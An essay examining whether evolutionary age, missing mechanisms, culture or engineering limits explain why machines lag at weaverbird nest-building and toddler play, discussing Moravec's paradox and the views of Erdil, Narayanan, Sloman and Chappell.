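# Why biological evolution and cultural learning make human-level competence hard to replicate in machines

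## The claim, its two examples and what it has to explain

Early computers did well at tasks that educated adults find difficult, such as algebra and chess, but badly at tasks that animals and small children manage without instruction. One common explanation is that natural selection has shaped living things for more than three billion years, and humans also learn from earlier generations, whereas engineers have worked on artificial intelligence for only about seventy years. On this view, it is unsurprising that machines have been slow to match a bird building a nest or a toddler playing.

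The explanation runs together three assertions that need different kinds of evidence:

1. These competences are complex.
2. Evolution, and in humans culture, produced the complexity.
3. The complexity explains why machines lag.

Researchers can check the complexity of the behaviour by breaking it down and counting what it requires. They can check its origin by raising animals without certain experiences and seeing which skills still develop. The explanation for why machines lag is harder to test, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. Birds took a very long time to evolve flight, but engineers built aircraft within a few decades, without flapping wings. Anyone who blames the lag on evolution therefore has to say what animals gained from their long evolution that engineers cannot supply more quickly.

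### How a weaverbird builds

The male village weaverbird, a common African species, builds the outer shell of the nest, a kidney-shaped chamber about 15 centimetres long that hangs from a twig and has its entrance underneath. For *An Experimental Study of the Mechanisms of Nest Building in a Weaverbird* (1962), Collias and Collias kept eleven or twelve males in a Los Angeles aviary and saw them build more than 250 nests over three years. They cut, covered and turned some of the nests to find out what the birds were responding to.

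The male builds the shell from some 300 long strips of grass or palm leaf, tearing off and carrying each one separately. The strips have to be flexible, and he uses colour as a cue, since green leaves in the wild are usually fresh and pliable. Offered equal numbers of toothpicks in six colours, five caged males picked green 686 times out of 1,120, even though toothpicks of any colour are useless for weaving.

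To fasten a strip, the male often pins it against the twig with a foot and doubles back one end. He pokes that end alongside the twig with a quick vibrating movement. If it sticks, he lets go, moves his head to the other side and seizes it again. If it doesn't, he often tries another spot. He keeps reversing his winding direction and pushes ends through any holes he finds. Many strips end up looped so that a pull tightens them, as in a sailor's hitch, and other knots are rare.

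The shape of the nest depends largely on where he stands. He first closes a ring, then perches on its lower edge and keeps his feet there for most of the work. He pushes strips outward in front of him as far as his bill can reach, so the egg chamber is round and fitted to his body. He leans over backwards to build the antechamber and entrance behind him. Once the mesh of the roof is too fine to thread, he switches from weaving long strips to tucking in short, broad ones. He slows or stops when the roof no longer lets in light.

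He also makes repairs. When the experimenters removed the egg chamber from a fresh nest, the male built a new one. But other interventions fooled him. After they tipped a nest back by 90 degrees, the male wove the entrance down to the horizontal again, adding a useless hood. They got one male to extend a finished entrance tube to 30 centimetres, several times the normal length, by repeatedly threading a loose strip into it.

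Collias and Collias concluded that each stage of the nest provides the cues for the bird to end that stage and start the next. A bird that works this way doesn't need a mental picture of the finished nest. *Perspective* (2019), a review of the mechanics of packed filaments, likewise attributes part of the intricacy of weaver nests to simple construction rules and to stigmergy, in which the half-built structure prompts the builder's next act. The nest is therefore more complicated than the rules for making it, which weakens the first assertion somewhat.

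I would be a mistake to trim it too far, though.

The two researchers followed their own list of movements by hand and produced a passable nest, so the list must be close to complete, but they used human eyes and fingers to do it. To follow the list, a builder must be able to spot a loose end, feel whether a strip is holding and steer its bill accordingly. Collias and Collias observed in *The Development of Nest-Building Behavior in a Weaverbird* (1964) that young males need practice at some of this, including when to let go of a strip.

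Robots struggle with those unstated abilities. Roboticists class ropes, cables and grass strips as deformable linear objects. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block, but a rope can bend anywhere along its length. *RopeDreamer* (2026) attributes the difficulty of handling ropes to their non-linear dynamics and the many states they can take. *Robotic Manipulation of a Rotating Chain with Bottom End Fixed* (2025) adds the problem of underactuation, meaning that a gripper controls only a point or two and the rest of the strand moves without direct control. Experiments with ropes usually take place on a flat surface, where friction holds the rope in the shape the robot leaves it. The weaverbird's strip hangs in the air and may spring back. Researchers still devote whole projects to knots alone. *TWISTED-RL* (2026) deals with tying them without human demonstrations,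 and *RoboHitch* (2026) with tying hitches, the weaverbird's main fastening.

### An ordinary hour for a toddler

In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Adolph, Cole and colleagues recorded children of 12 to 19 months at free play in a laboratory playroom with toys, stairs and a small slide. The children averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. One of the researchers told *Popular Science* that the count rose to about 4,000 steps when the caregiver wasn't playing with the child. Little of this was the steady, straight-line walking described in textbooks. The children moved in short bursts, veered off and stopped halfway to pick up lint.

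Infants also spend much of their time handling objects. For *Infant exuberant object play at home* (2021), Herzberg, Fletcher and colleagues filmed 40 children aged 13 to 23 months during two-hour home visits and logged 10,015 bouts of handling something, with a median length of 9.8 seconds. The bouts took up 60% of the children's time, according to the study's press release, SRCD's *Let Babies Play!* (2021), and boxes, cabinet doors and remote controls got as much attention as toys. Most of the families were white, well educated and living in New York, so the mix of objects may be quite different elsewhere.

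The hour also involves other people. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen*, a study of infants playing with their grandparents, describes social play as attending to the same object as a partner. A child who watches an adult open a box sees what the box is for and may then try the lid.

These pose several problems for engineers. *Variety Wins*, which uses soccer-playing robots to study how infants learn to walk, points out that no step recurs in exactly the same way or under the same conditions. A walker must keep adjusting to the floor, its body and whatever it is carrying. Dexterous manipulation, as roboticists call the skilled handling of objects, requires finding out a new object's weight, stiffness and slipperiness by touch while already gripping it. Someone learning from a demonstration must work out which parts of the movement mattered and reproduce them with a body of a different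 size and shape.

The toddler example is stronger evidence of complexity than the bird example, because it is hard to see how a short set of cues and movements could generate this hour of behavior, as Collias and Collias nearly showed for the nest. But it is weaker evidence of inherited skill, because a child who takes thousands of steps a day clearly gets some of that competence from practice.

### Selection, learning and training

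Natural selection happens when individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some of the differences affect how many offspring survive. Over generations, useful variants become more common without anyone planning it. *Convergent evolution of elaborate nests as structural defences in birds* discusses how predators, brood parasites (birds that lay their eggs in other birds' nests), climate, and females' choice of mates may have shaped weaver nests. These pressures can explain why better nests spread, but not how much of the builder's skill is in the genes. For the baya weaver, an Asian relative, *The first complete mitochondrial genome sequence of the common Baya weaverbird* describes it as unclear whether the decisions behind the nest's structure are under genetic control at all.

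Within-lifetime learning changes one individual through its own experience. A skill is innate if it is present, or reliably develops, without the specific experience that would teach it. Many skills are partly innate and partly learned, since selection can also produce an animal that is good at learning a skill instead of one that has it innately. According to Edge's *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, higher intelligence across primates, marsupials, birds and whales goes with having few young, a long period of dependence and heavy parental investment. A long childhood is then also a product of evolution, and it gives the young animal time to learn.

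What an individual learns is lost at death unless others learn it by watching, copying or being taught, which is called social learning. When each generation improves on what it received, the result is cumulative culture, which is knowledge that no individual could have invented alone, such as metalworking or calculus.

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values, or weights. During training, a program measures the network's error on some examples as a number $L$, the loss, and nudges every weight $w$ in the direction that lowers it:

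$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size, and the program repeats the update many times. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network usually learns to predict pieces of human-made text, images or video. Later stages adjust it with chosen examples or with rewards for success.

People disagree about what pretraining corresponds to in biology, and the answer affects how efficient machine learning looks beside a child's. Pretraining resembles evolution in that it gives a model a prior, meaning the assumptions a learner has before it sees the data of a new task. But it also adjusts a single system in response to data, which looks more like individual learning, and that data is largely a record of human culture. Someone who likens pretraining to evolution will compare a toddler's few years with only the later, smaller stages of training,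 while someone who likens it to childhood will count every word the model has read, which makes the machine look extremely wasteful.

### The uneven record of 2026

By October 2026, the strongest AI models score close to full marks on tests of research-level mathematics and are also strong at programming and language, so it is no longer true in general that AI progress has been slow. But no robot can enter an unfamiliar home and do the ordinary chores there. Any explanation of why machines lag has to account for both facts, and one that predicts slow progress everywhere is already wrong.

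Much of the literature predates this split. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was easier to make computers perform at an adult level on reasoning tests than to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. Aaron Sloman's 2017 paper *Gaps Between Human and Artificial Mathematics* listed toddlers, squirrels and nest-building birds alongside Archimedes and Euclid as discoverers that no working AI system could match. These statements are good evidence of what machines could do at the time, but anyone who repeats them today has to check each skill again.

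### Four accounts of the lag

Moravec's evolutionary account is that a skill is hard for machines because natural selection refined it over a very long time. The missing-mechanism account comes from Sloman and Jackie Chappell, who argue in *Natural and Artificial Meta-Configured Altricial Information-Processing Systems* that evolution came upon powerful kinds of information processing that scientists and engineers have yet to rediscover. The cultural account, which draws on anthropologists such as Robert Boyd and Joseph Henrich, attributes much of human competence to a population's shared knowledge, which individuals acquire from one another. The engineering account attributes the difficulty to data, computing power, sensors, feedback and research effort. Its supporters can cite Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, who argues that general methods with more computation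 tend to beat built-in human knowledge.

A supporter of the engineering account can accept that a nest is complex and that evolution shaped its builder, but still deny that this is why robots lag. Proof that weaverbirds inherit their skill would therefore not refute that account. Comparing the accounts' predictions is more useful. If the age of a skill matters most, machines should master the oldest skills last. If a mechanism is missing, progress from more data and computing power should reach a limit that only a new kind of design can pass. If the cultural account is right, machines should do best where people have written their knowledge down and worst where they pass it on by demonstration. If the engineering account is right, machines should master skills roughly in the order in which data and reliable, easy-to-get feedback become available. Mathematics is young in evolutionary terms,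 thoroughly written down and easy to check, so machines' success there fits three of the four accounts about equally well.

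## The view that older skills are harder because evolution refined them longest

Hans Moravec developed his evolutionary account while working on a robot rover that steered using camera images. In an appendix to his thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he observed that plants and animals that stay put have neither image-forming eyes nor complex nervous systems. Among animals that move about, considerable intelligence arose at least three times: in the line from fish to mammals, in birds, and in octopuses and squid. The last ancestor that octopuses share with humans was a worm-like creature with a few neurons, so intelligence evolved separately in the two lines. Moravec took this as a sign that moving around in a varied world favours the evolution of general intelligence, and that building mobile robots might lead engineers to it too.

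The well-known version of the argument is in Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988), a book on the future of robots. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who rejects the argument, quotes its central passage at length in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay he published in January 2026 in his newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*.

Moravec argues that the brain's large sensory and motor regions hold a billion years of experience of the world and how to survive in it. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thinks it works only because this older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Natural selection has therefore had ample time to make people superb at seeing and moving, but very little to make them good at reasoning. On this view, human reasoning should be easier for engineers to match than human sight, because people reason much less well than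 they see.

Researchers did not expect perception and movement to be harder for machines than reasoning. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. By then, pure reasoning programs did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributes the surprise to people not noticing skills that everyone has. People admire a chess champion because most people play badly and, until computers came along, they had no better player to compare him with. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arguing that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since programmers can now write a much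 stronger chess program without great difficulty.

### What Moravec thought machines lacked

Moravec also tried to measure the gap by comparing the retina's circuits for detecting edges and motion with computer-vision programs that did a similar job. He estimated that a machine would need a billion calculations a second to match one retina and, scaling up, ten trillion to match the whole brain.

Moravec used arithmetic as his example at the other extreme. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years computing π by hand to 707 digits, but only the first 527 were correct. In 1989 a new computer produced more than a billion digits during a few months of testing. Moravec concluded that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at narrow kinds of reasoning such as chess and proving theorems, and a million times worse at perception,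 movement and common sense.

Moravec thought machines mostly lacked computing power, which was getting cheaper every year, so he never considered the gap permanent. Kirkus Reviews quoted his 1988 forecast that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. In a later article, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he expected two or three more decades of hardware progress to close the millionfold gap. He granted in *ripples and puddles* that missing ideas might plausibly have held back machine reasoning, but he found that explanation preposterous for the trouble with sensing, given the megabytes of raw data that eyes and ears take in every second.

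John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", doubted the emphasis on hardware early on. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he saw no guarantee that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He conceded that the shortest path might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

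That increase in computing power has since happened. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, estimated that the brain performs $10^{14}$ to $10^{16}$ operations per second. This is ten to a thousand times Moravec's figure, but Erdil still found it comparable to the rate of a single H100, a processor that AI companies buy by the thousand. Yet robots still cannot do the chores in an unfamiliar house. The cost and power consumption of such chips may be part of the reason, but a shortage of computing power no longer looks like the main one. Moravec's other suggestion, that selection organised the sensory and motor parts of the brain very efficiently, has held up better.

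### Elapsed time as a measure of difficulty

Rodney Brooks, who led the mobile robot group at MIT, reached a similar conclusion from the timeline of evolution. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he dates the first single cells to 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish and vertebrates to 550 million, mammals to 250 million, humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million, and writing to less than 5,000. He infers that most of that time went into developing the ability to move around and sense the surroundings well enough to survive and breed. Because language, expert knowledge and reason came last, he also infers that they are "rather simple" once the rest is in place.

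The dates don't quite show that older skills are harder because evolution refined them longest. By Brooks's own count, almost three billion years passed before the first fish, and for much of that time nothing on Earth had eyes, limbs or nerves. Vertebrates have existed for 550 million years, about a sixth of the total, which is still far longer than the 2.5 million years of humans. But elapsed time measures difficulty only if selection favoured better reasoning all along and failed to produce it, and most animals may have had little use for better reasoning.

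Moravec's octopus example can also support the opposite view. If good eyes and clever brains evolved more than once, they were presumably fairly easy for natural selection to produce, whereas algebra appeared in only one species. Someone who judged a skill's difficulty by how often it evolved, rather than how long ago, could conclude that reasoning was the hard part.

Brooks considered whether symbols were the key invention in his timeline, since progress became very fast once evolution had produced them. If so, AI researchers could skip everything that came earlier. He rejected this because mobile robots that planned with symbols performed worse than robots that reacted directly to their sensors. He had a good case for robots, but the models that now do well at research-level mathematics came much closer to the shortcut he rejected. They learned mainly from text and images and never had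 to navigate a room. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) makes the more general claim that a system can be intelligent without any intuition for the physical world. The paper adds that a machine could in theory acquire such intuition without a body, although having a body makes the problem much more tractable.

Brooks's own robots pose another problem for this view. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that could detect only whether something was near. Their control program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates, yet they dodged obstacles, wandered about and chased moving objects. Animals have been doing all of these things for hundreds of millions of years. Some ancient skills are evidently easy to build, at least in a simple form, so age alone can't make a skill hard.

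### Old and under heavy selection

Erdil accepts that age is not enough, and argues that machines should struggle with a skill if it is old and if doing it better brought a large advantage in survival or reproduction. Age matters because selection is slow. Even when laboratory bacteria face an antibiotic, resistant individuals can take hundreds of generations to become the majority. The size of the advantage matters because a skill can exist for a very long time even if doing it better makes little difference to survival or reproduction.

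He thinks selection improved the brain's design and its way of learning, since a genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. His evidence that the brain has better algorithms is indirect. Leading AI systems already use at least as much computing power as a brain and far more data, so if their algorithms were equally good, they would be superhuman at every task. They do outperform humans at some tasks. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer questions about them, which no human can do.

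Erdil offers communication as a counterexample to Moravec. Animals signalled to one another long before humans existed, yet computers exchange data far faster than any two humans can. If age alone determined difficulty, communication should be hard for machines. He argues that an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly, so communication faced little selection until human culture took off.

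The conclusion is more convincing than the example. Data rates measure how fast information is transmitted, but much of what a toddler does when communicating is working out what another person wants, and faster transmission doesn't help with that. Birdsong and alarm calls may well have faced strong selection, too. The robots Tom and Jerry are a clearer counterexample to Moravec's view, but they also pose a problem for Erdil's, because avoiding obstacles is both an old skill and essential to survival.

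Erdil could reply with a caveat he mentions briefly. More time under selection helps only if a better design exists. Evolution may have found a good enough way to avoid bumping into things early on, and the hundreds of millions of years that followed may have added little. The argument therefore applies only to skills that are old, that selection favoured doing well, and that had a lot of room for improvement.

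Nobody can tell from the history of life whether the third condition holds. Erdil thinks there was room for improvement in perception and movement partly because AI systems do poorly at some tasks. He admits this is not decisive. The reasoning is also close to circular, since the theory was meant to explain why machines perform poorly.

### Small differences between people

Applying this theory requires a way to tell which skills selection has worked on, and Erdil proposes looking at how much people differ. Strong selection over a long time weeds out inferior versions and leaves people much alike. Nobody expects one person's metabolism to be ten times more energy-efficient than another's for genetic reasons, but Erdil thinks their productivity in mathematical research could easily differ that much. A large gap between the median person and the best, after equal training, should therefore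 mean that evolution has only lightly optimised the skill and that machines will master it early.

Erdil also uses this to explain more fully why the paradox feels strange. People judge how hard something is by how far the best performers are ahead of everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling one's muscles. Erdil thinks the true order is the reverse.

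The argument depends heavily on the condition "after equal training." Toddlers take more than two thousand steps an hour at play, so nearly all adults have had far more practice at walking than at algebra. Some of the similarity in how people walk must come from that practice. The choice of test matters too. Almost everyone can pick up a cup, but people differ widely in how well they handle a violin or a scalpel. There is also no common scale for comparing a tenfold gap in research output with a gap in grip control. Erdil himself says the measure doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many.

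He predicted from these ideas that abstract research, software engineering, art without physical skill and parts of management would be automated before plumbing, car repair or surgery. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used the theory to score more than 19,000 tasks in the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The scores combine performance differences with three other factors: how much data exists, how much of the task is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering scored as most exposed to automation, and maintenance, agriculture and construction as least exposed.

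Nobody measured how much workers differ, so this result is weaker support for Erdil's theory than it appears. Instead, three language models rated tasks from 0 to 2 using written instructions. One model rated only about 60% of the tasks, and Schaal kept those that at least two models had rated. He concedes that the examples in the instructions may have biased the ratings towards the expected answer. The exercise shows that language models can apply Erdil's theory fairly consistently, which they could presumably also do if the theory were wrong.

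### Which tasks researchers notice

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and plot one against the other. He thinks the paradox seems true because AI researchers pay attention only to the tasks in half of the plot.

His four-cell grid sorts tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines. Some tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright an image is, and programmers solve thousands of these without anyone remarking on it. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered ancient script, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. Researchers do work on tasks like playing soccer, which is hard for machines, because people do it easily and so they know it is possible. Companies invest in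 tasks like searching the web because machines can easily do something useful that people find hard.

A made-up example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 in each cell. Difficulty for people then tells you nothing about difficulty for machines, and the correlation is zero. Now suppose researchers discuss all the tasks in the soccer and web-search cells but only 10 from each of the other two. Among the tasks they discuss, the correlation is

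$$\phi = \frac{10 \times 10 - 100 \times 100}{110 \times 110} \approx -0.82$$

This would look like strong support for the paradox, even though the tasks had not changed. In a notice of the essay, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) accordingly presents the paradox as reflecting technologists' values more than the facts.

The objection is a strong argument against the popular slogan that whatever is hard for humans is easy for AI. It does not show that difficulty for humans and difficulty for AI are uncorrelated, because there is no agreed list of all tasks from which to draw a fair sample, and Narayanan has not counted the tasks in each of his four cells.

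Erdil's version mostly withstands these objections, since he never relied on the slogan. He holds that difficulty for humans is at best weakly related to difficulty for machines, and he predicts from a skill's evolutionary history instead. Stock prices are not a counterexample, because his theory is about what selection did for brains, which has no bearing on how predictable a market is. Judging brightness is a more serious problem. Animals have responded to light for far longer than they have had brains, and it matters to survival, yet a cheap light meter can measure brightness. Erdil has to use his caveat again and say that there was little room for improvement. That may well be true, but an engineer in 1950 could not have learned it from the theory.

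Erdil does not rebut the complaint that nobody has tested his view. He calls it speculative and says it rests on less evidence than one would like, but he does propose a way to test it. Researchers could train a group of people for the same number of hours on a range of unfamiliar tasks, record the spread in their performance and compare it with how soon machines mastered each task. That would be a much better test than asking language models for their opinion.

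### Reasoning and vision as test cases

Narayanan also denies that reasoning has proved easy for machines. Moravec praised programs such as STRIPS, a planner from the 1970s that solved problems like how to stack blocks. These programs worked in closed domains with a full set of rules but failed on real-world problems. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which is itself easy for people and hard for machines.

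This is a fair criticism of how people use Moravec's paradox, but less fair of Moravec himself. In 1991 he claimed that computers equaled people only in "very narrow areas" of rational thought. He grouped common sense with perception among the things computers did a million times worse than people. His example of a program without common sense was a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle.

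In January 2026, Narayanan said that AI reasoning able to replace human expertise in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was still very much an unsolved problem. Nine months later, that is too sweeping. Models now do very well at research-level mathematics, where the ideas a problem will need, unlike the legal moves in chess, cannot be listed in advance. Models are still tested on problems that have definite answers and that someone else chose. But his broader claim that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth has become hard to defend for mathematics.

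One of Narayanan's explanations has held up much better. He suggested that what limits AI reasoning may be a lack of verifiers, or ways to find out quickly and reliably whether an answer is right. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against tests, but it can't write a million legal arguments and learn at once which are good. If this is correct, what matters is whether machines can check the answers, and we can infer rather little about law from success in mathematics. Narayanan also concludes that the limits have nothing to do with biology, which puts him close to the engineering account.

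He also speculated that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that nobody can build it without the perceptual machinery underneath. The mathematics results count against this and favor Moravec and Erdil, since the models that produced them have nothing like an animal's mastery of its surroundings. But the results don't vindicate STRIPS, because they required neural networks and a vast quantity of human writing.

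Vision is the hardest case for the evolutionary account. Animals have depended on it for hundreds of millions of years, and Moravec made it one of his main examples. Yet around 2012 machines became dramatically better at recognising objects in photographs, years before they could hold a fluent conversation. As Narayanan points out, researchers had worked out most of the underlying ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*. The improvement came when researchers ran those ideas on graphics processors, chips that perform many calculations at once.

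In his defense, Moravec had always said that vision needed more computing power. But in 1991 he also listed neural networks and massive parallelism among the fads that produce simple demonstrations and then stall on real problems, and machine vision later succeeded by combining the two.

Erdil can point out that recognising objects in a photograph is only part of seeing, and that animals use their eyes mainly to guide movement. He also expects machines to master a skill earlier when they can train on far more examples than a person meets in a lifetime, and the internet supplied enormous numbers of photographs. This defence is reasonable, but it means that plentiful data can make up for a skill's long history under selection. It also makes robots a poor test of his theory, because dexterous manipulation is old and useful but there is very little recorded data about it. People have uploaded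 billions of photographs but hardly any measurements of what their fingers feel. Separating the two explanations would require data on handling objects at the scale that vision researchers had. If robots trained on it still needed far more practice than people do, that would support Erdil's theory. If they improved as quickly as machine vision did, the age of the skill would have mattered much less than he thinks.

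## The view that evolution found kinds of reasoning engineers have not

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, doubts that more data would be enough for every skill. He thinks that animals and small children understand what is possible and impossible in space, and that a system which only collects statistics can learn only what is likely. In his view, the age of a skill matters less than how it works, and nobody yet knows how this spatial understanding works.

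Many of Sloman's examples are things that toddlers find out at home. He points out in *Why (and how) did biological evolution produce mathematicians?* that pulling a string attached to a toy first straightens the string and then moves the toy, and that counting objects from right to left gives the same number as counting from left to right. An abstract from Sussex University's Centre for Cognitive Science includes another example, from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. A child who walks along a row of houses and back passes the same houses in the opposite order on the way back. She first learns this by walking, but she can come to see that it must be true.

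Sloman calls such discoveries "toddler theorems". Kant held that such knowledge neither rests on observation nor follows from definitions by logic alone, and Sloman has defended this view since his 1962 thesis. Sloman conjectures that toddlers and some animals go through a "phase transition", after which they can reason about new situations instead of relying on generalisations from old ones.

### Two solid rings

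Suppose two solid metal rings lie side by side on a table. However anyone slides or turns them, they will never link. A person could learn this by trying. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a chance from past trials, gives the probability of success on the next attempt after $n$ failures and no successes as

$$P = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

After 1,000 failures this is about 0.1%. More failures reduce it but never bring it to zero. Sloman (2018) argues in *Biologically Evolved Forms of Compositionality* that even a probability of zero is not the same as impossibility. For example, an idealised dart has zero probability of landing on any particular mathematical point of the board, yet it always lands on one of them.

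What people grasp about the rings is the reason they cannot link. Each ring is a closed loop with no gap, so one would have to pass through the solid metal of the other. Mathematicians can make this exact. Stretch an imaginary film across one ring, then count how often the other ring passes through it, adding 1 for a crossing in one direction and subtracting 1 for a crossing in the other. The total is the linking number, which is 0 for separate rings and 1 or −1 for linked ones. Gauss found a formula for it:

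$$Lk = \frac{1}{4\pi}\oint_A\oint_B \frac{(\mathbf{r}_A-\mathbf{r}_B)\cdot(d\mathbf{r}_A\times d\mathbf{r}_B)}{|\mathbf{r}_A-\mathbf{r}_B|^3}$$

Here $\mathbf{r}_A$ and $\mathbf{r}_B$ are points on the two rings. As long as the rings don't touch, the distance between those points never reaches zero, so the value can only change gradually as the rings move. But the value is always a whole number, and it can't move gradually from one whole number to another, so it stays constant.

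Sloman (2020), in *Varieties Of Evolved Forms Of Consciousness, Including Mathematical Consciousness*, says that even relatively young children can see that linked rings will not come apart. They do this without calculating the linking integral, which nobody did before the nineteenth century. Sloman asks what their brains do instead, and he doesn't think anyone can answer.

### What small children understand

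Sloman also describes a 17.5-month-old child with a pencil as "apparently testing a conjecture in 3D topology". Topology is the study of properties, such as being linked, that survive bending and stretching. This is his interpretation of one child's play, and toddlers repeat movements for many reasons. At about that age, children rarely manage to turn a block to fit a matching hole, though they are much better at it by 22 months.

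Experiments with infants partly support him. Kibbe and Leslie (2016) cite findings that babies of two and a half months expect an object to enter a container only through its open end. But babies don't use height to judge whether a container will completely hide an object until 7.5 months, or whether a tube will until 14 months, even though the tube is the same cylinder with a hole through it. A child with a general grasp of spatial necessity should not need another six months to deal with the hole, so babies seem to learn about containers and tubes separately.

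Older children can also do worse than the infant studies suggest. In *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, two-year-olds failed tasks that required them to know that one solid object cannot pass through another. Noticing that something impossible has happened is evidently easier than predicting where an object must end up. Sloman accepts that some of this understanding comes late, citing evidence from the psychologist Jean Piaget that most children are five or six before they understand that one-to-one matching carries over, so that if every cup has a saucer and every saucer has a spoon, the cups and spoons must match too. These findings make toddlers a less impressive benchmark than his examples imply.

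### Whether statistics can lead to necessity

Sloman is right that a list of outcomes cannot explain why something is impossible. He concludes from this that a system trained on statistics cannot understand impossibility, but this step is doubtful. A network trained on examples may learn a procedure that works for every case, so it is not necessarily limited to computing probabilities of past events.

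Evolution is an awkward example for Sloman because natural selection cannot grasp necessity, yet on his account it produced brains that can. He calls it a "blind theorem prover". If a blind process can build a mechanism that understands impossibility, training could in principle build one too. Sloman denies that evolution trained animals on data, because the data did not exist. Evolution had no labelled examples, but each animal's success or failure at breeding provided feedback for selection.

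Some of his examples are also easier for computers than he suggests. He shows a drawing of nine blocks, based on one by the Swedish artist Oscar Reutersvärd, in which each block looks properly placed but the whole arrangement could not exist. Sloman traces the impossibility to relations such as "further away". If block A is further away than B, and B is further away than C, then C cannot be further away than A, so a drawing that shows all three relations depicts something impossible. Given a list of these relations, a short program can find the contradiction. Getting the list from the drawing is harder, but that is a problem of vision.

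More radically, Sloman suspects that digital computers may be the wrong kind of machine. Geometrical thinking often involves imagining a shape as it changes smoothly, and chemistry combines smooth changes with sudden ones, as when molecules bind or separate. Sloman wonders whether Alan Turing had this in mind when he turned to the chemistry of growing organisms in 1952. But Sloman knows of nobody who can explain how chemical processes in a brain would enable someone to discover a theorem of Euclid, so the idea remains a research direction without a worked-out mechanism.

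### Preset skills and skills built in stages

Sloman's work with Jackie Chappell, a Birmingham biologist, is more concrete. Biologists call a species precocial if its young are capable soon after birth or hatching, and altricial if they start out helpless. Chicks peck for food as soon as they hatch and deer can run with the herd within hours, whereas humans, hunting mammals and nest-building birds need a long period of care. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, Sloman and Chappell (2005) apply the distinction to individual skills, since most animals have both kinds.

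Evolution is likely to preset a skill if the animal has no chance to learn it, if mistakes would be fatal or if learning would take too long. Young blackcaps migrate alone the first time, so no other bird can show them the way. Atlantic salmon recognise predators without first having to survive an encounter with one. Learning is more useful when the world is unpredictable. Prey is less predictable than grass, which may be why grazing animals have many preset skills and predators tend to develop slowly. Learning also takes a lot of resources, because parents have to feed and guard the young, and the human brain alone uses about 20% of the body's resting energy.

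The same trade-offs apply to robots. Sloman and Chappell recommend preset skills for flight control, where a beginner's mistakes could be disastrous, and learned skills for a robot that cares for elderly people in varied homes. They reject the idea that such a robot could start with only a general ability to learn from rewards. They suggest that animals also have an innate drive to experiment, and that they store what they discover in reusable chunks even when it brings no immediate benefit. For example, an infant who can pick things up and move a hand to its mouth may combine the two into a single action.

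Learning chunks of actions can greatly reduce the number of sequences an animal has to try. Suppose an animal has five basic actions and a problem takes twelve of them in the right order. There are $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, possible sequences. If the animal has already learned three useful chunks of four actions each while playing, it has eight options at each step and needs only three steps, which leaves $8^3 = 512$ sequences. This reduction depends on learning the right chunks, so an animal needs some inherited guidance about what is worth playing with.

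Sloman and Chappell think evolution provides this guidance in stages. In *How to build an information gathering and processing system*, Chappell, Demery and colleagues (2012) distinguish pre-configured competences, which are present at birth, from meta-configured ones, which develop in ways that earlier learning has made possible. New Caledonian crows, for instance, begin with stereotyped ways of handling objects and can take several years to use tools as well as adults do.

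On this theory, genes that become active later in development supply general patterns, and what the animal has already learned fills in the details. Sloman's main human example is language. Children inherit a capacity to develop language, but the speech or signing around them helps determine what they do with it. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a new sign language together after a teacher could offer them only a simple one. Children can therefore go beyond the language they receive, but the example doesn't show that the timing of gene activity is responsible. Sloman admits that his account of the mechanism is still far too schematic.

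Erden and Faltings (2025) also argue that machine learning lacks mechanisms known from evolutionary developmental biology, the study of how changes in the way organisms grow can produce new forms. They compare machine learning with an older theory of evolution that focused on how small genetic changes gradually accumulate and largely left out growth. Most neural networks do keep the same layout during training while their weights change. But the comparison alone cannot show that machines need to grow to reason well.

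### Construction kits

Sloman extends the idea of reusable chunks to evolution. Since 2011 he has worked on the Meta-Morphogenesis project, an attempt to trace how living things acquired new ways of processing information, from the simplest organisms to human mathematicians. Its main concept is the construction kit. Physics and chemistry supply the fundamental kit, from which all life is built. Evolution has used it to make derived kits, whose parts are larger and already do something useful. Building a complex design from these parts takes far fewer steps than starting from basic chemistry.

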